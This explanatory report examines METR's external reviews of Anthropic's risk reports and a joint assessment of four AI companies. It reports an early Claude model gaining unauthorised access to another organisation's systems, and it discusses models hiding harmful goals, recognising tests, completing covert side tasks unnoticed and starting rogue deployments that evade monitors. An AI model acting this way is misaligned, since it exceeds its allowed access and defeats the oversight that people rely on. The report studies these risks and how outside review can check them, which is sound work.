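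METR's review led Anthropic to improve the report before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three and nine. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more issues than the drop in the totals. Anthropic also followed METR's advice to say more about how the models differed from earlier ones.

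On 12 March 2026, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had more doubts about the argument than in the pilot. It rated 15 claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight, compared with three of 16 in the pilot. The comparison probably exaggerates the decline in quality, because the pilot ratings applied to a report Anthropic had already corrected, while the main March review assessed the report as METR first received it.

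METR had two major objections. One concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and investigations used to look for harmful goals in the model. Many of these used artificial scenarios that the model might have recognised as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from such an assessment.

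The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. Anthropic had also made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

Some of the smaller findings depended on METR's access. An automated scan of the model's training tasks, which looked for rewards that might encourage power-seeking, had failed on 4 per cent of them. Anthropic told METR this privately and said that people had done a basic check of those tasks, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in its experiments on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it slightly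 more likely that the report's other experiments contained undetected errors.

### What weeks of public use added

METR agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new signs of ability. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without this evidence, which did not exist at launch.

Before the release, METR could have found the same weak claims, asked about the failed scans and seen the model misbehave in its own tests. It could also have asked for a better measure of the model's abilities while Anthropic still had time to delay the release. It couldn't have observed how the model behaved with the public. A review at that point might still have supported the release, but with less confidence, and someone would have had to decide whether that confidence was enough to go ahead.

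Weeks without a visible incident are stronger evidence against some dangers than others. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 2 per cent. If a dangerous model would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a visible incident in that time, seeing none lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would have only a 5 per cent chance, because it sabotages things covertly, the estimate falls only to 1.9 per cent. Several of the routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report, such as hidden flaws in computer code, are covert in this way.

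The absence of known incidents also depends on how hard people have looked. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Nobody at Anthropic noticed until August, so METR could not have taken the incident into account in March.

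This incident happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR said about public use, and it might not have changed METR's conclusion. But it would have been relevant to a review of whether the model might take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three others, but missed this one. It found this one later, among transcripts it was gathering for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

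A company could give reviewers some of this evidence earlier by releasing a model to a small group first. OpenAI learned a good deal from limited internal use of its long-running model, but a small group of trusted users would reveal little about rare failures or determined attackers.

### A missing answer in a staff survey

METR's next review, on 8 May 2026, was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

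Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which, with so few responses, made the staff look more united than they were.

The argument also had a gap that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, but a model could speed up AI research substantially, and dangerously, long before it could do all of the work.

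METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of evidence that again came from after the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate after accounting for Anthropic's planned corrections.

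The review also covered a model that was no longer Anthropic's strongest. METR noted that its conclusions did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had made an early version of that model available internally on 24 February, the day it published the report. *joanv's Shortform* asks whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview. The current 30-day rule for internal models addresses this problem, but only once Anthropic determines that a new model is significantly riskier.

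### A joint assessment of four companies

In its earlier reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR tried to build its own assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

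METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that was very hard to find and shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

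The Hugging Face break-in soon made the warning look reasonable. The trouble at OpenAI began on 12 May, less than two months after METR's assessment period ended. The case doesn't fit METR's definition perfectly, because OpenAI had started the agents, though it had not permitted the attack. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment, but even a sound general warning did not lead it to turn on its monitors for every risky test.

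The assessment had two advantages over a review tied to a launch. It covered models that the public might never see, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. The companies could still remove private information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR also acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after an unwelcome finding. METR avoided comparing the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said its need for good relationships with the companies had affected these choices, but it stood by its conclusions.

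### More access and more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members had company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic gave up any veto over publishing the team's risk analyses. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

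METR's next review, on 20 October, still followed the old terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section of the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part, but did neither. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

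METR had much more information for its review of the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So a company and its reviewer can agree that a model is not yet very dangerous but disagree about whether it is time to prepare for more dangerous models.

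The public can't examine most of the evidence behind that judgement. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible explanations.

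Deeper access therefore improved METR's view but not readers'. Readers now have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is independent enough to disagree with Anthropic. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's full findings on the first three hacking incidents it had disclosed.

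### How much the reviews can bear

METR has accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews, usually with reservations about how the company got there.

| Published | Subject | METR's view of the risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | A model might pursue harmful goals without writing its reasoning down |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The model might recognise tests, and its abilities had no firm upper limit |
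| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the August report | Low | Questions about the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research in the August report | Low | Models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The reservations are good evidence that outside reviewers find errors a checklist would miss. Anthropic had surveyed its staff and reported the results, so checking only that the survey was done would have found nothing wrong. METR found that the survey couldn't support the conclusion. Outside testing of Anthropic's internal monitoring has also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

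The five agreements are harder to interpret. The risk may have been low each time, in which case an honest reviewer would have agreed each time. The agreements don't show whether METR would publicly contradict a company when doing so could stop a launch. Some of Anthropic's claims were also hard to test. In March, METR complained that the company had never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals.

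Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, too small and too weak to hold it to account. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules cover the individuals on a review and their managers, so METR could comply by choosing its reviewers carefully. But METR as an organisation would still need to stay on good terms with the companies.

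The harsh review in May suggests that METR doesn't just tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should help with staffing. But it still relies on AI companies for access to their models and for the tokens (units of model use) it needs for its research. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. As Gyges points out, bank supervisors get their authority from the government, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

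Review has also been slow compared with the pace of new models. METR published its March review 29 days after the date of the version it assessed. Its review of the February report on automated research came 73 days after that report, and its two reviews of the August report took 67 and 83 days. By November, nearly four months had passed since Anthropic assessed the models in the August report, and METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Embedded staff may work faster because they won't have to request each piece of evidence separately.

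Outsiders also can't always measure what they need to. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the test could not distinguish a long day's work from more than a week's. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to automated research were becoming harder to measure. Better access doesn't solve this, because the company has the same difficulty measuring them.

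Outside review also covers some risks better than others. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk finding for Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic gave outsiders an early version of the model to assess for risks such as autonomy but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little compute on one test to show its full ability. They pointed out that a million tokens from Fable 5.1 cost $50, while a scientist in the field earns the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour, so a longer attempt would have been affordable. Although the reviewers could raise this doubt from published information, only Anthropic could run the longer test.

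It is also doubtful that any of the five reviews changed a release. The reviews of Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 came out after the models were public, so they could influence only later decisions. The August report also covered an unreleased model, which a review could still have affected. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models 25 days after METR's November reviews, but Amodei attributed the pause to the pace of development. The timing alone is weak evidence that METR influenced it.

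The clearest effects of outside review so far are that Anthropic corrected its reports and found an incident it had missed. Those changes could lead to better launch decisions later, particularly if Anthropic moves reviews ahead of approval, as it says it hopes to. Under the current policy, a reviewer can publish a critical assessment but can't block a launch, and management still decides whether the company's own assessment was adequate.
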